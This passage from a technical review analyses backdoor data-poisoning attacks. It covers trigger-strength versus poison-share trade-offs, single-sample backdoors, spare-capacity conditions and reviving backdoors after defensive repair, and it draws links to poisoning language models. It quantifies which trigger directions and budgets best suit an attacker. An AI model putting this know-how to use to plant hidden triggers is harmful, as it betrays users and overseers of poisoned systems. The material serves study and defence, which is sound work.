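The quadratic neuron can also use s². This averages 1 on clean points and A² + 1 on poisoned ones, so its link with the label is proportional to πA², and so is the size of β. A triggered input has an s² of about A². The push from the squared feature is therefore proportional to

πA² × A² = πA⁴ = πα⁴T⁴.

Without poison β is zero, so the poisoned samples create the detector. To keep the ASR the same as π shrinks, the attacker of the linear classifier has to keep πα² constant, and the attacker of the quadratic neuron has to keep πα⁴ constant. The required strengths are therefore

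α ∝ π^(−1/2) for the linear classifier,

α ∝ π^(−1/4) for the quadratic neuron.

The quadratic neuron still has its linear part. When π is small, the squared feature adds a push A²/2 times as large as the linear one. The added push is half the linear one for a trigger of one standard deviation and 12.5 times the linear one for a trigger of five. Feature learning therefore helps an attacker much more with strong triggers than with faint ones.

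### A worked example

The push can't grow forever, because least squares stops increasing the weights once the model fits the poisoned points. For small π and strong triggers, Seddik and Seddik found

linear classifier: ASR ≈ Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] · e/(e + 2)), with e = πα²T²,

quadratic neuron: ASR ≈ Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] · q/(q + 4)), with q = πα⁴T⁴.

Both start at Φ(−S), the error rate without a backdoor, and approach the same ceiling, Φ(S + 1/S). Since S + 1/S is at least 2, the ceiling is at least 97.7%. Feature learning lets the attacker reach this ceiling with a smaller trigger but doesn't raise it.

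Take S = 1.5 and T = 1. Clean accuracy is then 93.3%, and the ceiling on the ASR is 98.5%. For an ASR of 90%, the expression inside Φ has to equal 1.28. The factor (1 + 2S²)/S is 3.67, so the fraction after it has to be (1.28 + 1.5)/3.67, or about 0.759. This gives e = 6.29 and q = 12.57, and the required strengths are

α = √(6.29/π) for the linear classifier,

α = (12.57/π)^(1/4) for the quadratic neuron.

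| π (share of source class) | Share of whole training set | α, linear classifier | α, quadratic neuron | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 25.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 79.3 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005% | 251 | 18.8 | 13.3 |

Seddik and Seddik warn that a security audit based on a linear model would greatly overestimate the trigger strength an attacker needs, and that the error grows as the share of poisoned data falls.

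The formulas are approximations. At π = 0.01, the one for the quadratic neuron underestimates what the attacker needs, giving 6.0 when the exact solution is about 7.7. The two values get closer as π shrinks.

All of these triggers are large relative to the data. The class centres are three standard deviations apart, so even a trigger of 6.0 moves a point twice that distance. Such a trigger can still be small in absolute terms if the clean data vary little in the trigger's direction.

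The backdoor also barely affects overall clean accuracy, because the terms proportional to π cancel out. Accuracy falls slightly on the source class and rises by the same amount on the target class, about 0.28 percentage points in the worked example at π = 0.01. A defender who checks the classes separately could in principle see this shift, but it is small enough to be lost in the noise of an ordinary test.

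### Which direction needs the smallest trigger?

Both budget curves are proportional to 1/T, so the attacker wants T to be large. Because the formula for T contains the inverse of Σ, T is 1 divided by the standard deviation in the trigger's direction when the trigger lies along one of the data's principal axes. Moving the trigger from an axis with a standard deviation of 2 to one with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises T from 0.5 to 2, so a trigger a quarter as strong is enough.

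Seddik and Seddik state the opposite in their text. They describe T as large in directions where the data already vary a lot, and conclude that triggers hidden in this variation are easier to plant. Their formula contradicts this. The formula is more reliable, since their proofs use it and it agrees with Wang and colleagues' result that the lowest-variance direction is best for the attacker.

The mistake changes the meaning of the experiments, which used the direction of highest variance to represent a stealthy attacker. According to the formula, the attacker needs the largest trigger in that direction. The exponents stay the same because T multiplies the whole curve by a constant.

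### Tests on four datasets

Seddik and Seddik tested the theory on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image sets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they estimated the class centres and the covariance, drew 10,000 artificial training points from a normal distribution with those values, and poisoned them. For values of π between 0.01 and 0.36, they then searched for the smallest α that reached an ASR of 60% or 90%. On all four datasets, the fitted exponents were about −1/2 for the linear classifier and −1/4 for the quadratic neuron.

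These are the results at π = 0.01, with the quadratic neuron first in each pair:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR, α = 1 | ASR, α = 3 | ASR, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93%, 93% | 8%, 8% | 30%, 14% | 70%, 33% |
| MNIST | 97%, 85% | 97%, 15% | 99%, 28% | 100%, 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97%, 94% | 95%, 7% | 99%, 10% | 99%, 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71%, 66% | 53%, 33% | 97%, 28% | 99%, 42% |

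On the synthetic data, adding the squared feature made no visible difference at α = 1, as the theory predicts for a faint trigger. On MNIST at the same strength, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared feature and 15% without it. The 15% is no higher than the linear classifier's error rate on clean data, so that model had essentially no backdoor.

The MNIST comparison probably exaggerates the effect of feature learning. The theory predicts the same clean accuracy for both models, but the quadratic neuron was 12 points more accurate. When both classes scatter in the same way, a linear classifier is the best possible for clean data, so the squared feature shouldn't help. So the two models probably differed in some other way too.

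The image tests used artificial points that have the averages and covariance of real images but not their edges, shapes or textures. The close fit therefore shows that the mathematics works for realistic values of S and T, but not that networks trained on photographs follow the same exponents. The smallest π tested was 0.01, so applying the results to the much lower shares common in language-model training is extrapolation.

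Seddik and Seddik trained a neural network in both regimes. On all four datasets, feature learning required a smaller trigger at every share of poisoned data they tested. This supports the direction of the effect, but they report fitted exponents only for the two simple models.

Fixing u in advance also simplifies the problem, because a real network has to learn the trigger's direction during training. In a check with S = 1.5 and π = 0.1, the neuron learned a direction that gave 95% of the maximum response to a trigger of 4 standard deviations and 64% to one of 16. The ASR was within three percentage points of the best any direction could achieve. According to the theory, the quarter-power law applies as long as the response is above roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 32% at π = 0.01 and 10% at π = 0.0001.

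For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a neuron frozen in a random direction would typically respond at about 2% of the maximum, so it would behave almost like a linear classifier. Seddik and Seddik treat lazy training as linear for this reason. But a real lazy network has many frozen neurons, which together might detect the trigger much better than one can.

### Does this explain near-constant poison counts?

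If the trigger's strength stays the same, both of Seddik and Seddik's formulas require a fixed share of poison, so the number of poisoned samples has to grow in proportion to the dataset. The theory therefore doesn't explain the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with the training data, although Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible explanation.

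Suppose an attack reaches an ASR of 90% at π = 0.01 in the worked example. If the dataset grows 100-fold while the number of poisoned samples and the trigger stay the same, the ASR falls to about 8% in both models, barely above the 6.7% error rate without a backdoor. To bring the ASR back to 90%, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong for the linear classifier and 3.2 times as strong for the quadratic neuron.

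Feature learning therefore reduces the attack's dependence on the poisoned share but doesn't eliminate it. Souly and colleagues saw no such collapse when they enlarged a fine-tuning dataset a hundredfold without changing the trigger. Their text triggers also have no obvious equivalent of α that an attacker could increase.

The theory assumes an unlimited supply of training data with a given mixture of clean and poisoned data, so the number of poisoned samples never appears in it. It therefore can't show that a model needs, say, 50 such samples to learn a trigger. Seddik and Seddik leave finite datasets for future work.

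Small image experiments also point to a roughly constant count. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the trigger the same and varied the size of the training set. They used two classes from MNIST and two from CIFAR-10, and tested poisoned shares from 1% to 10% in steps of one percentage point. The table gives the lowest share that brought the ASR above 95%, with the number of poisoned images in brackets:

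| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | more than 10% | 4% (80) |
| 4,000 | 4% (160) | 3% (120) |
| 6,000 | 3% (180) | 3% (180) |
| 8,000 | 2% (160) | 2% (160) |
| 10,000 | 2% (200) | 1% (100) |

For MNIST training sets of 4,000 images or more, the required share of poisoned images halved as the set grew, while the required number stayed between 160 and 200. If the required share were fixed, the percentage would be the same in every row. However, the networks trained on more data also had more weight updates in which to learn the trigger. This may explain why 200 poisoned images gave an ASR of only 69% in the smallest MNIST set.

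### Other exchange rates

The quarter-power law comes from the square in the quadratic neuron, and other kinds of feature learning can give other exponents. By the same reasoning, a neuron that cubed its feature would produce a push proportional to πα⁶, so the required strength would grow only in proportion to π^(−1/6) as π shrinks.

Li and Liu analysed a two-layer convolutional network, a simple version of a common type of image classifier, which also learns features. Each image in their model contains one of K useful features, all of size 1, and the trigger replaces an unimportant patch. They proved that the backdoor succeeds, along with high clean accuracy, if

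(poison count) × (trigger's ℓ2 size)² is much larger than n/K,

where n is the number of training images. There are further technical conditions, including that only a small part of the data is poisoned. For a fixed K, the trigger strength that guarantees success grows as the poisoned share to the power −1/2, as for Seddik and Seddik's linear classifier, even though this network learns features.

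The two results don't contradict each other. Li and Liu's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so weaker triggers might also work. They describe training as a race between the trigger and the useful features. Each useful feature appears in about n/K images, so when there are more of them, each is rarer and the trigger has less competition. A simplified calculation of learning speeds shows the network learning the trigger first when

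(poison count) × (trigger's ℓ2 size)³ is much larger than n/K.

This gives an exponent of −1/3, between Seddik and Seddik's two values. With this exponent, an attacker who poisons a tenth as many images would need a trigger about 2.2 times as strong.

Li and Liu also varied the trigger's opacity and the poisoned share together on real images. Halving the opacity halves the trigger's ℓ2 size. With 6,000 training images, these were the lowest shares that gave an ASR of at least 90%:

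| Trigger opacity | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 3% |
| 75% | 3% | 4% |
| 50% | 4% | 7% |
| 25% | 8% | more than 10% |

On CIFAR-10, a trigger a quarter as strong needed about four times as much poisoned data. The linear law predicts 16 times as much, and the quarter-power law predicts 256 times. On MNIST, halving the trigger's opacity raised the required share from 3% to 7%, whereas the two laws predict 4 and 16 times the original share. These networks therefore needed less extra poisoned data to learn moderately faint triggers than either law predicts.

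The steps of one percentage point make these ratios imprecise, but the laws still don't fit CIFAR-10, where the true ratio is probably between 3.5 and 8. A more likely explanation for the mismatch is that even a solid trigger needs some minimum number of examples, which a theory that assumes unlimited data leaves out. Making a solid trigger stronger would then do little to reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. The faintest MNIST trigger had an ASR below 1% even with 10% of the data poisoned, so the trade-off can also fail when the trigger is too weak.

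The tradeoff can differ for attacks that keep correct labels. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, doubling a faint trigger's strength had a larger effect than tripling the poisoned share, a result that fits the budget curves better. *RPP* (2026), a study of poisoned-sample detection, found that a high ASR was hard to maintain for every attack it tested when both the trigger and the poisoned share were small.

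Attacks on real networks can also go from failing to succeeding more abruptly than the formulas predict. In *Checkerboard* (2026), which tested another attack with correct labels, the ASR rose from 59% to 84% when the number of poisoned images in the IN-100 dataset increased from 460 to 520. In the worked example with S = 1.5, the same 13% increase in poisoned samples would raise an ASR of 59% to only about 63%.

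## Can a trigger be too strong, and can one poisoned sample be enough?

A training trigger can be too strong if the test trigger stays the same size. In linear models, the attack works best at a moderate training strength and weakens beyond it. A ResNet-18 showed the same pattern. A single poisoned sample can be enough, at least for linear models and some simple neural networks, but the proofs require that sample to be very large or to lie in a direction unused by the clean data.

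### A fixed test trigger

Attackers sometimes have less freedom to alter test inputs than training data. Someone who wants to fool a street-sign classifier may only be able to put a small sticker on the real sign, but can edit the poisoned training images freely. Flynn and colleagues therefore fixed the strength of the test trigger and worked out how strong the training trigger should be.

The data have two classes, normally distributed around μ and −μ with the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker picks samples from the class at −μ, amounting to a share ρ of the whole training set, adds a trigger αv to each and changes its label from −1 to +1. The direction v has length 1, so α is the trigger's ℓ2 size. The victim trains a linear classifier, which gives an input x the score θ·x and predicts +1 when the score is positive. The trained weights θ minimise the average loss plus a penalty on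 large weights, (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Flynn and colleagues let the number of training samples and the number of values per sample grow together at a fixed ratio. This is closer to real image data than the classical assumption of far more samples than values. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used about 9,600 training images with 3,072 values each, a ratio of 0.32. At a fixed ratio, the random errors in the learned weights never average out completely, however large the dataset becomes.

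### Why the trigger's influence peaks and then falls

The attack depends on h = v·θ, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger's direction. For the squared loss, and apart from terms that vanish in high dimensions,

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²),

where

A = ρV(1 + 2(1 − ρ)M),

B = 1 + M,

C = ρV(1 + (1 − ρ)M).

M and V compare the class difference and the trigger's direction with the scatter of the data:

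M = τ·μᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹μ and V = τ·vᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹v.

I is the identity matrix, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that corrects for the limited amount of training data and doesn't depend on the trigger's strength. When the penalty λ is small, V is about 1 divided by the variance of the clean data in the trigger's direction. The formula assumes that this direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, which is usually roughly true of a small patch in a corner.

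The numerator Aα represents the pull of the poisoned samples. A stronger trigger makes the direction v a clearer signal of the label +1, so h grows at first. B is the part of the resistance to this pull that doesn't depend on the trigger.

The term Cα² appears because strongly triggered samples are easy to fit. A poisoned sample has an average score of αh − m, where m = μ·θ is the average score of clean samples in the +1 class. The squared loss is smallest when the poisoned sample's score is 1. If α is large, a small h reaches that score and a larger h would overshoot it, so for very strong triggers h is close to (1 + m)/α, which shrinks as α grows.

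Setting the derivative of h to zero gives the strength at which the influence peaks:

α*² = B/C = (1 + M) / [ρV(1 + (1 − ρ)M)].

With M = V = 1, this becomes α* = √(2/(ρ(2 − ρ))). The peak is at about 4.5 when 5% of the training set is poisoned and about 10 when 1% is. With fewer poisoned samples, the attacker can make the training trigger stronger before it starts to backfire.

A test trigger of strength α_test adds α_test·h to the score of an input from the −1 class, whose average score is otherwise −m. The attack works on more than half of these inputs when this push is larger than m. With M = V = 1 and 5% poisoned, the formulas give:

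| Training strength α | Learned weight h | Push, test strength 4 | Push, test strength equal to α | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.49 | 1.23 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.28 | 1.41 | 0.49 |

With the test trigger's strength fixed at 4, the attack works on more than half of the inputs at training strengths of 2, 4.5 and 10. It works on fewer than half at 1 and 20, which are about equally ineffective.

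Adding poisoned samples increases h when the training trigger is weak or moderate, but reduces it slightly when the trigger is extremely strong. In this example, at a poison fraction of 5%, the reduction occurs above a trigger strength of about 47.

Flynn and colleagues proved that a peak also exists for the logistic loss, which is more common in classification. Under this loss, a sample clearly on the correct side of the boundary has almost no effect on training. Strongly triggered samples soon end up there, and h then falls towards zero at least as fast as a multiple of (log α)/α.

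### Why there is no peak when both triggers grow

In the model of Seddik and Seddik, the attack success rate (ASR) never declines as the trigger gets stronger, because the test trigger grows along with the training trigger. Under that rule, the formula for the squared loss gives a push of

α·h = Aα²/(B + Cα²),

which rises steadily towards A/C, or about 1.49 in the example. The weight h still shrinks at high strengths, but the larger test trigger makes up for it. The two results agree, and the fourth column of the table shows the same levelling off.

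Feature learning probably doesn't remove the peak either. Seddik and Seddik's formulas for small poison fractions imply that the strength of their quadratic neuron's trigger detector is proportional to πA²/(4 + πA⁴), where π is the poisoned share of the source class and A is the training trigger's size in standard deviations. As A grows, this strength rises and then falls. At π = 0.01 it peaks at about 4.5 standard deviations, compared with about 14 for their linear classifier, so strengthening the training trigger might start to weaken the backdoor at a smaller trigger size in a feature-learning model.

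Even at the best training strength, the attacker still faces the trade-off in the budget curves. The maximum of h is A/(2√(BC)), which is proportional to √ρ when ρ is small. In the example, it falls from 0.164 at ρ = 5% to 0.075 at ρ = 1%. An attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned data therefore needs a test trigger about ten times as strong, as in the budget curve for linear classifiers.

### Clean accuracy rises with the training trigger

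Wang and colleagues found that a very faint trigger lowers clean accuracy because the poisoned samples act like mislabelled examples. With a strong trigger, the classifier can fit the wrong label through the trigger's direction without changing its other weights. In the example, m would be 0.45 with an invisible training trigger and would approach 0.49 as the trigger grows.

This improves accuracy only because the training data are limited. Clean accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Φ is the normal distribution function used for the budget curves. With unlimited data and a strong trigger, σ grows in proportion to m, so accuracy stays the same. With limited data, σ also includes noise that doesn't grow with m, so a larger m raises accuracy. Flynn and colleagues calculated that this noise makes up about a fifth of the score variance for logistic regression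 on CIFAR-10.

An ordinary accuracy test is therefore even less likely to reveal a strong training trigger than a faint one, although the strong trigger may be easier to see in the training images.

### The ResNet-18 experiment

Flynn and colleagues tested whether these effects occur in a deep network by training a ResNet-18 to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5% of the training data by brightening a 2×2-pixel patch in the corner of airplane images and labelling those images "automobile". With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they varied the training trigger's ℓ2 size from 0 to 1.5 in 20 equal steps and kept the test trigger at 0.5. A size of 0.5 raises each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 0.14, or 37 on a 0–255 scale, and a size of 1.5 raises each by about 110 on that scale. They repeated every setting 25 times with different splits of the data.

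As the training trigger got stronger, clean accuracy rose, while the ASR rose to a peak and then declined. Logistic regression on the same images behaved the same way and closely followed the theoretical curves.

The peak in the network came at a strength below 1.5, whereas the worked example puts it at 4.5 for the same poison fraction. These results are compatible because the example assumes V = 1, and the peak's position depends on how much the images vary in the trigger's direction. But the network experiment used only one poison fraction, so it doesn't show whether the peak moves to higher strengths at smaller fractions, as the formula predicts. It also covered only two classes and only attacks that change labels. Attacks that keep correct labels may behave differently, because the model can then fit the poisoned samples without using the trigger.

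### The best direction for the attacker

The trigger's direction affects h only through V, and a larger V gives a larger h at every training strength. V is largest in the direction in which the clean data vary least, so the formula confirms Wang and colleagues' result that this direction is best for the attacker.

When λ is small, halving the standard deviation of the clean data in the trigger's direction makes V four times as large. This doubles the peak value of h, and the attacker reaches that peak with a training trigger half as strong.

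Flynn and colleagues also tested 20 directions with the ResNet-18, from those in which the images vary most to those in which they vary least. With both triggers at size 0.5, the attack worked best in the low-variance directions. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so low-variance directions tend to be fine patterns in which neighbouring pixels change in opposite ways.

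### Backdoors from a single sample

The smallest poison counts that worked in experiments ranged from a few images to hundreds of documents. In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that one sample can be enough for linear models, and a 2026 revision extended the proof to some neural networks. Wang and colleagues' bound for triggered inputs is of little use here because, with one poisoned sample among n, it multiplies the model's error by n.

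For classification, the victim trains a linear model with weights w by minimising

½‖w‖² + c · Σ max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)),

where the sum runs over all training samples x with labels y of +1 or −1. Each sample adds to the loss until its score is at least 1 on the correct side. The number c sets how much the data count relative to the penalty on large weights.

The attacker picks a random direction and adds one sample p of length r in that direction, with the label +1. Let R be the length of the longest clean sample, and let q be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, of the angle between p and any clean sample. The backdoor is certain to work if

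r > ½ · (nqR + √(n²q²R² + 4/c)).

The proof shows that no other outcome could be the minimum of the loss. Suppose the trained classifier gave p a score below 1, and consider a small change of the weights towards p:

- The loss on p would fall at a rate of c·r².
- The loss on the clean samples would rise at a rate of at most c·nqRr, because each of them overlaps with p by at most qRr.
- The penalty on large weights would rise at a rate of less than 1.

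If r satisfies the condition, the fall is larger than the two rises combined. The total loss could then still go down, so the classifier was not at its minimum. The trained classifier must therefore give p a score of at least 1.

At test time, the attacker adds a trigger, a multiple of p, to an input. If no clean input scores below −b, adding b·p raises every score to at least 0. Making p larger doesn't weaken the attack here, because the test trigger grows with it.

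The attacker needs to know the size n of the training data, the maximum length R, the output limit b, the value of c and how the victim trains the model, but doesn't need to see any of the data. Linear regression is harder because the attacker wants an exact number as the output. The proof for regression also assumes that the attacker can query the trained model to adjust the trigger's strength for each input.

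### How large the sample has to be

The guarantee can require a very large poisoned sample. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any one image, but the bound has to hold even for the image that is least perpendicular to it. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, q is below about 0.094 with 99% probability. The term nqR is then about 4,700R, so the guarantee requires a sample roughly 4,700 times as long as the longest clean image. No image can be nearly that long if its pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1.

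The required length also grows almost in proportion to the number of clean samples, so an attacker who keeps the poison count at one needs a larger perturbation. This trade-off between poison count and perturbation size is worse for the attacker than in the budget curves because the proof allows for the worst case, in which every clean sample counteracts the poison as strongly as possible.

If the attacker knows a direction that the clean data never use, such as a pixel that is always black, the clean samples offer no resistance. For classification, the condition then shrinks to

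r > 1/√c,

whatever the number of clean samples. With c = 1, any length above 1 is enough.

When the trigger lies along a direction that the clean data does not use, the backdoor has no effect on clean inputs. The weight vector splits into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it. The model's outputs on clean samples depend only on the perpendicular part, and its output on the poisoned sample depends only on the other. The squared length of the weight vector is the sum of the two parts' squared lengths, so training solves two separate problems. The perpendicular part is therefore the same as it would be without the poison, and tests on clean data cannot reveal the backdoor. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding an input value that was always zero in the clean data. Across 100 test samples, the clean and poisoned models' predictions were the same to two decimal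 places.

When the clean data do use the direction, the poison can do some harm, but a single sample has little effect. Peinemann and colleagues show that when a fraction 1/n of the training data is poisoned, the model's error on clean inputs is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times its error on the poisoned mixture. With 50,000 samples, this factor is 1.00002.

### From linear models to neural networks

The extension to neural networks covers ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The layers must be very wide and have no bias terms, the constants usually added at each layer. The proof first shows that a large enough poisoned sample p eventually gets a positive score during training. As before, how long p must be to plant the backdoor depends on the number of clean samples.

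Activating the backdoor relies on a special property of networks without bias terms. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so

f(x + αp) = α · f(p + x/α).

When α is large, x/α is tiny, so the trigger swamps the original input and the network responds almost as if it had received p alone. To know how large α must be, the attacker also needs an upper bound on how quickly the network's output changes around p. This bound depends on the trained weights, so the attacker needs to know more than for a linear classifier.

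Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven datasets, including handwritten digits, spam emails and CIFAR-10 images grouped into vehicles and animals. They used linear models and ReLU networks with three to five hidden layers, and averaged the results over ten runs. One poisoned sample gave an ASR of 100% in the classification tasks, with at most a modest drop in clean accuracy. In the regression tasks, the attack was less precise when the attacker couldn't query the model.

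The poisoned samples were also far smaller than the proofs require. On CIFAR-10, the spam data and a medical dataset, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean sample. The test trigger stayed within that length on the spam data, but on CIFAR-10 it was about four times as long as the longest clean image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change that large pushes many pixels out of range, so an attacker couldn't deliver it as an ordinary picture. The CIFAR-10 result therefore shows that one training sample can plant a backdoor, but not that a small trigger can activate it. Peinemann and colleagues left avoiding detection to future work.

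### Spare capacity as a condition for backdoors

An unused direction lets a model learn something extra without changing its behaviour on clean data. Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this idea into a general condition in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They consider inputs that practically never occur in clean data, and define a model class's memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of such inputs that it can label arbitrarily while still labelling ordinary data correctly.

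They proved that a backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least one for the sets of inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, and impossible if it is zero. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once. Some examples show what the capacity depends on:

- If the inputs have d values but the clean data occupy only s dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. With enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works as a trigger.
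- If the clean data fill a solid region with no gaps, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have a capacity of zero. A classifier that is right everywhere in the region has no freedom left.
- A more flexible model can have spare capacity even when the data fill the whole input space. If the correct labels change twice along a line and the model can represent up to 12 changes, the capacity is at least five.

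The second example is consistent with the results of Flynn and colleagues and of Seddik and Seddik, who planted backdoors in linear classifiers even though normally distributed data leave no direction unused. Manoj and Blum require the poisoned model to label clean data perfectly, so zero capacity rules out only backdoors that don't reduce clean accuracy. An attacker may be satisfied with one that reduces it by a fraction of a percentage point.

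Their theory also gives a sufficient number of poisoned samples, which is proportional to

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the probability that the attack as a whole fails. The VC dimension measures a model class's flexibility as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. The number of clean samples doesn't appear in the formula, so the poison fraction can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. This agrees with the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues found, whereas the theory of Seddik and Seddik requires a fixed poison fraction for a given trigger. The two theories differ because Manoj and Blum assume the model fits every training sample perfectly, so clean samples can't outweigh the poisoned ones as they can in a least-squares model.

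The formula can greatly overestimate how many poisoned samples an attack needs. Linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images have a VC dimension of 3,073, so for a failure rate of 10% the formula gives around 30,000 poisoned samples, ignoring the constant. Peinemann and colleagues needed only one, because they could choose its size and knew more about how the victim trains the model.

A trigger can also be so small that the victim may detect the poisoning. Suppose every clean sample is at least a distance γ from the boundary between classes, and the victim limits the size of the weights to what the clean data need. To learn a trigger no larger than γ, the classifier would have to raise its score from −1 to +1 within that distance, which takes weights twice as large as the limit allows. Manoj and Blum proved that, under these conditions, training on enough poisoned samples fails to reach zero loss,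 which can alert the victim.

### Where large networks break the assumptions

The proofs for linear models apply to the exact minimum of the loss, but large networks learn through stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights batch by batch and stops long before reaching an exact minimum. A single poisoned sample influences one update in each pass through the data, and later updates may erase its effect, as further training on clean data did in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. The one-poison theorems therefore don't guarantee that one ordinary document can backdoor a language model.

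The theorems also assume that the attacker can make a sample as large as necessary, but image files limit pixel values, and text has no equivalent of a sample a thousand times longer in one direction. Many large networks also rescale their internal values at each layer, and developers often cap the size of each update, so a huge sample has much less influence than in a linear model. The ReLU proof depends on the rule that scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, and both bias terms and rescaling break that rule.

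That proof also assumes that the weights stay close to their random starting values, and Peinemann and colleagues describe their results as most relevant to lazy training. The networks they tested had ordinary layer widths of 64 to 2,048 units and were still vulnerable, so the attack may work well outside the proof's conditions. Flynn and colleagues' proof of a peak is also limited, covering only models with fixed features and normally distributed data. The ResNet-18 results support the existence of a peak but not its exact position.

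The most doubtful assumption in Manoj and Blum's analysis is that some model in the class labels all clean data correctly and that training finds a model with no errors on the training set. Large image classifiers can often fit their training sets almost perfectly, but language models can't predict every next word. The VC dimension of neural networks tends to grow with the number of weights, so the formula would require millions of poisoned samples for a network with millions of weights. Turner and colleagues needed only 75 images on CIFAR-10.

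## How do the norm bound and the number of samples affect attacks on repaired models?

A small change to the trigger can often revive an attack that a defence had stopped, and the attack works better when the norm bound on that change is larger. Extra samples help an attacker who can read the repaired model's weights but barely help one who can only query it. The same method fools many models that never had a backdoor, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the original backdoor survived the repair.

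### Adjusting the old trigger

Suppose a defender receives a backdoored classifier and repairs it with a small set of clean images, for instance by fine-tuning. The original trigger now rarely works. The attacker still knows this trigger but can no longer change the model. Zhu and colleagues tested whether a small change to the trigger would restore the attack.

The attacker looks for a change Δ that solves

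minimise Σ [ −log p_target − λ · log(1 − p_rival) ] over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ.

The sum runs over the optimisation samples, which are images carrying the original trigger plus Δ. For each image, p_target is the probability the model gives the target class, and p_rival is the highest probability it gives any other class. The number λ sets the weight of the second term, and ρ is the norm bound.

The second term matters because the model picks the class with the highest probability. If the target class has a probability of 40%, the model picks it when two other classes have 30% each, but not when another class has 50%. The first term is the same in both cases, while the second is smaller when the model picks the target class.

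In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of seven backdoor attacks, poisoning 10% of the training set each time. The triggers included patches, blended images and slight warping. They then repaired each model with each of six defences and searched for a universal Δ for each of the 42 repaired models. The search used 1,000 optimisation samples and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 or, alternatively, an ℓ2 bound of 2.

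### Results on CIFAR-10

Across all 42 combinations, the adjusted trigger had an average ASR of 93.9% in white-box attacks and 59.9% in query-based ones. These are the averages for each defence:

| Defence | How it repairs the model | Original trigger | Adjusted, white-box | Adjusted, query-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | Reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it | 57% | 98% | 72% |
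| NAD | Fine-tunes the model with a second copy as its teacher | 29% | 97% | 54% |
| i-BAU | Trains the model to resist misleading perturbations | 7% | 85% | 60% |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes towards weights that tolerate small changes | 4% | 96% | 75% |
| SAU | Trains on perturbations that fool both the backdoored and the repaired model | 2% | 91% | 43% |
| FST | Resets the final layer and fine-tunes the model | 2% | 96% | 55% |

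The original trigger's ASR averages 57% after NC because NC removed three of the backdoors but left the ASR for the other four exactly as it was before the defence. Those four models were still backdoored, so attacks on them can't test whether a dormant backdoor can be revived. For the other three, the average ASR is 8% with the original trigger, 93% in white-box attacks and 56% in query-based ones.

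The white-box ASR was above 85% in 41 of the 42 combinations. In the other, a model repaired with i-BAU after an attack that gives every image its own trigger, it was only 22%. But the seven white-box figures for i-BAU may be unreliable, because the same figures appear elsewhere in the paper as the results of a transfer attack on FT-SAM, so one set is probably a copying error. Leaving out i-BAU would raise the white-box average to 95.7%, so the overall finding doesn't depend on it.

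Query-based attacks were much less consistent, and the search sometimes made the trigger worse. After NAD, one blended trigger still worked on 48% of images, but the version adjusted by the search worked on only 14%. An attacker who noticed this would keep the original trigger, so the averages slightly understate what a careful attacker could achieve.

### Larger norm bounds

Zhu and colleagues varied the norm bound only for white-box attacks, testing ℓ∞ bounds from 0.01 to 0.09 and ℓ2 bounds from 1 to 5. A high ASR was hard to reach with small bounds, but the ASR approached 100% with the largest bounds for both norms and all six defences.

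The drop at small bounds appears mainly in the ℓ∞ results, where the plotted rates start at around 20%, compared with around 80% for ℓ2. The two ranges begin at different sizes, so this gap doesn't show that ℓ2 attacks are more effective. On a CIFAR-10 image, the smallest ℓ∞ bound, 0.01, allows an ℓ2 change of at most 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, which is roughly half the smallest ℓ2 bound tested. The largest ℓ∞ bound, 0.09, allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 5, the same as the largest ℓ2 bound.

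The norm bound may affect attackers who can only send queries differently from attackers who can see the weights. A larger bound allows more effective perturbations, but the first group still has to find one through queries.

### More optimisation samples

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of optimisation samples from 100 to 1,000, using only the blended trigger. The ASR rose with more samples in white-box attacks but stayed about level in query-based attacks. They attribute the query-based result to the difficulty of finding one perturbation that works on many images.

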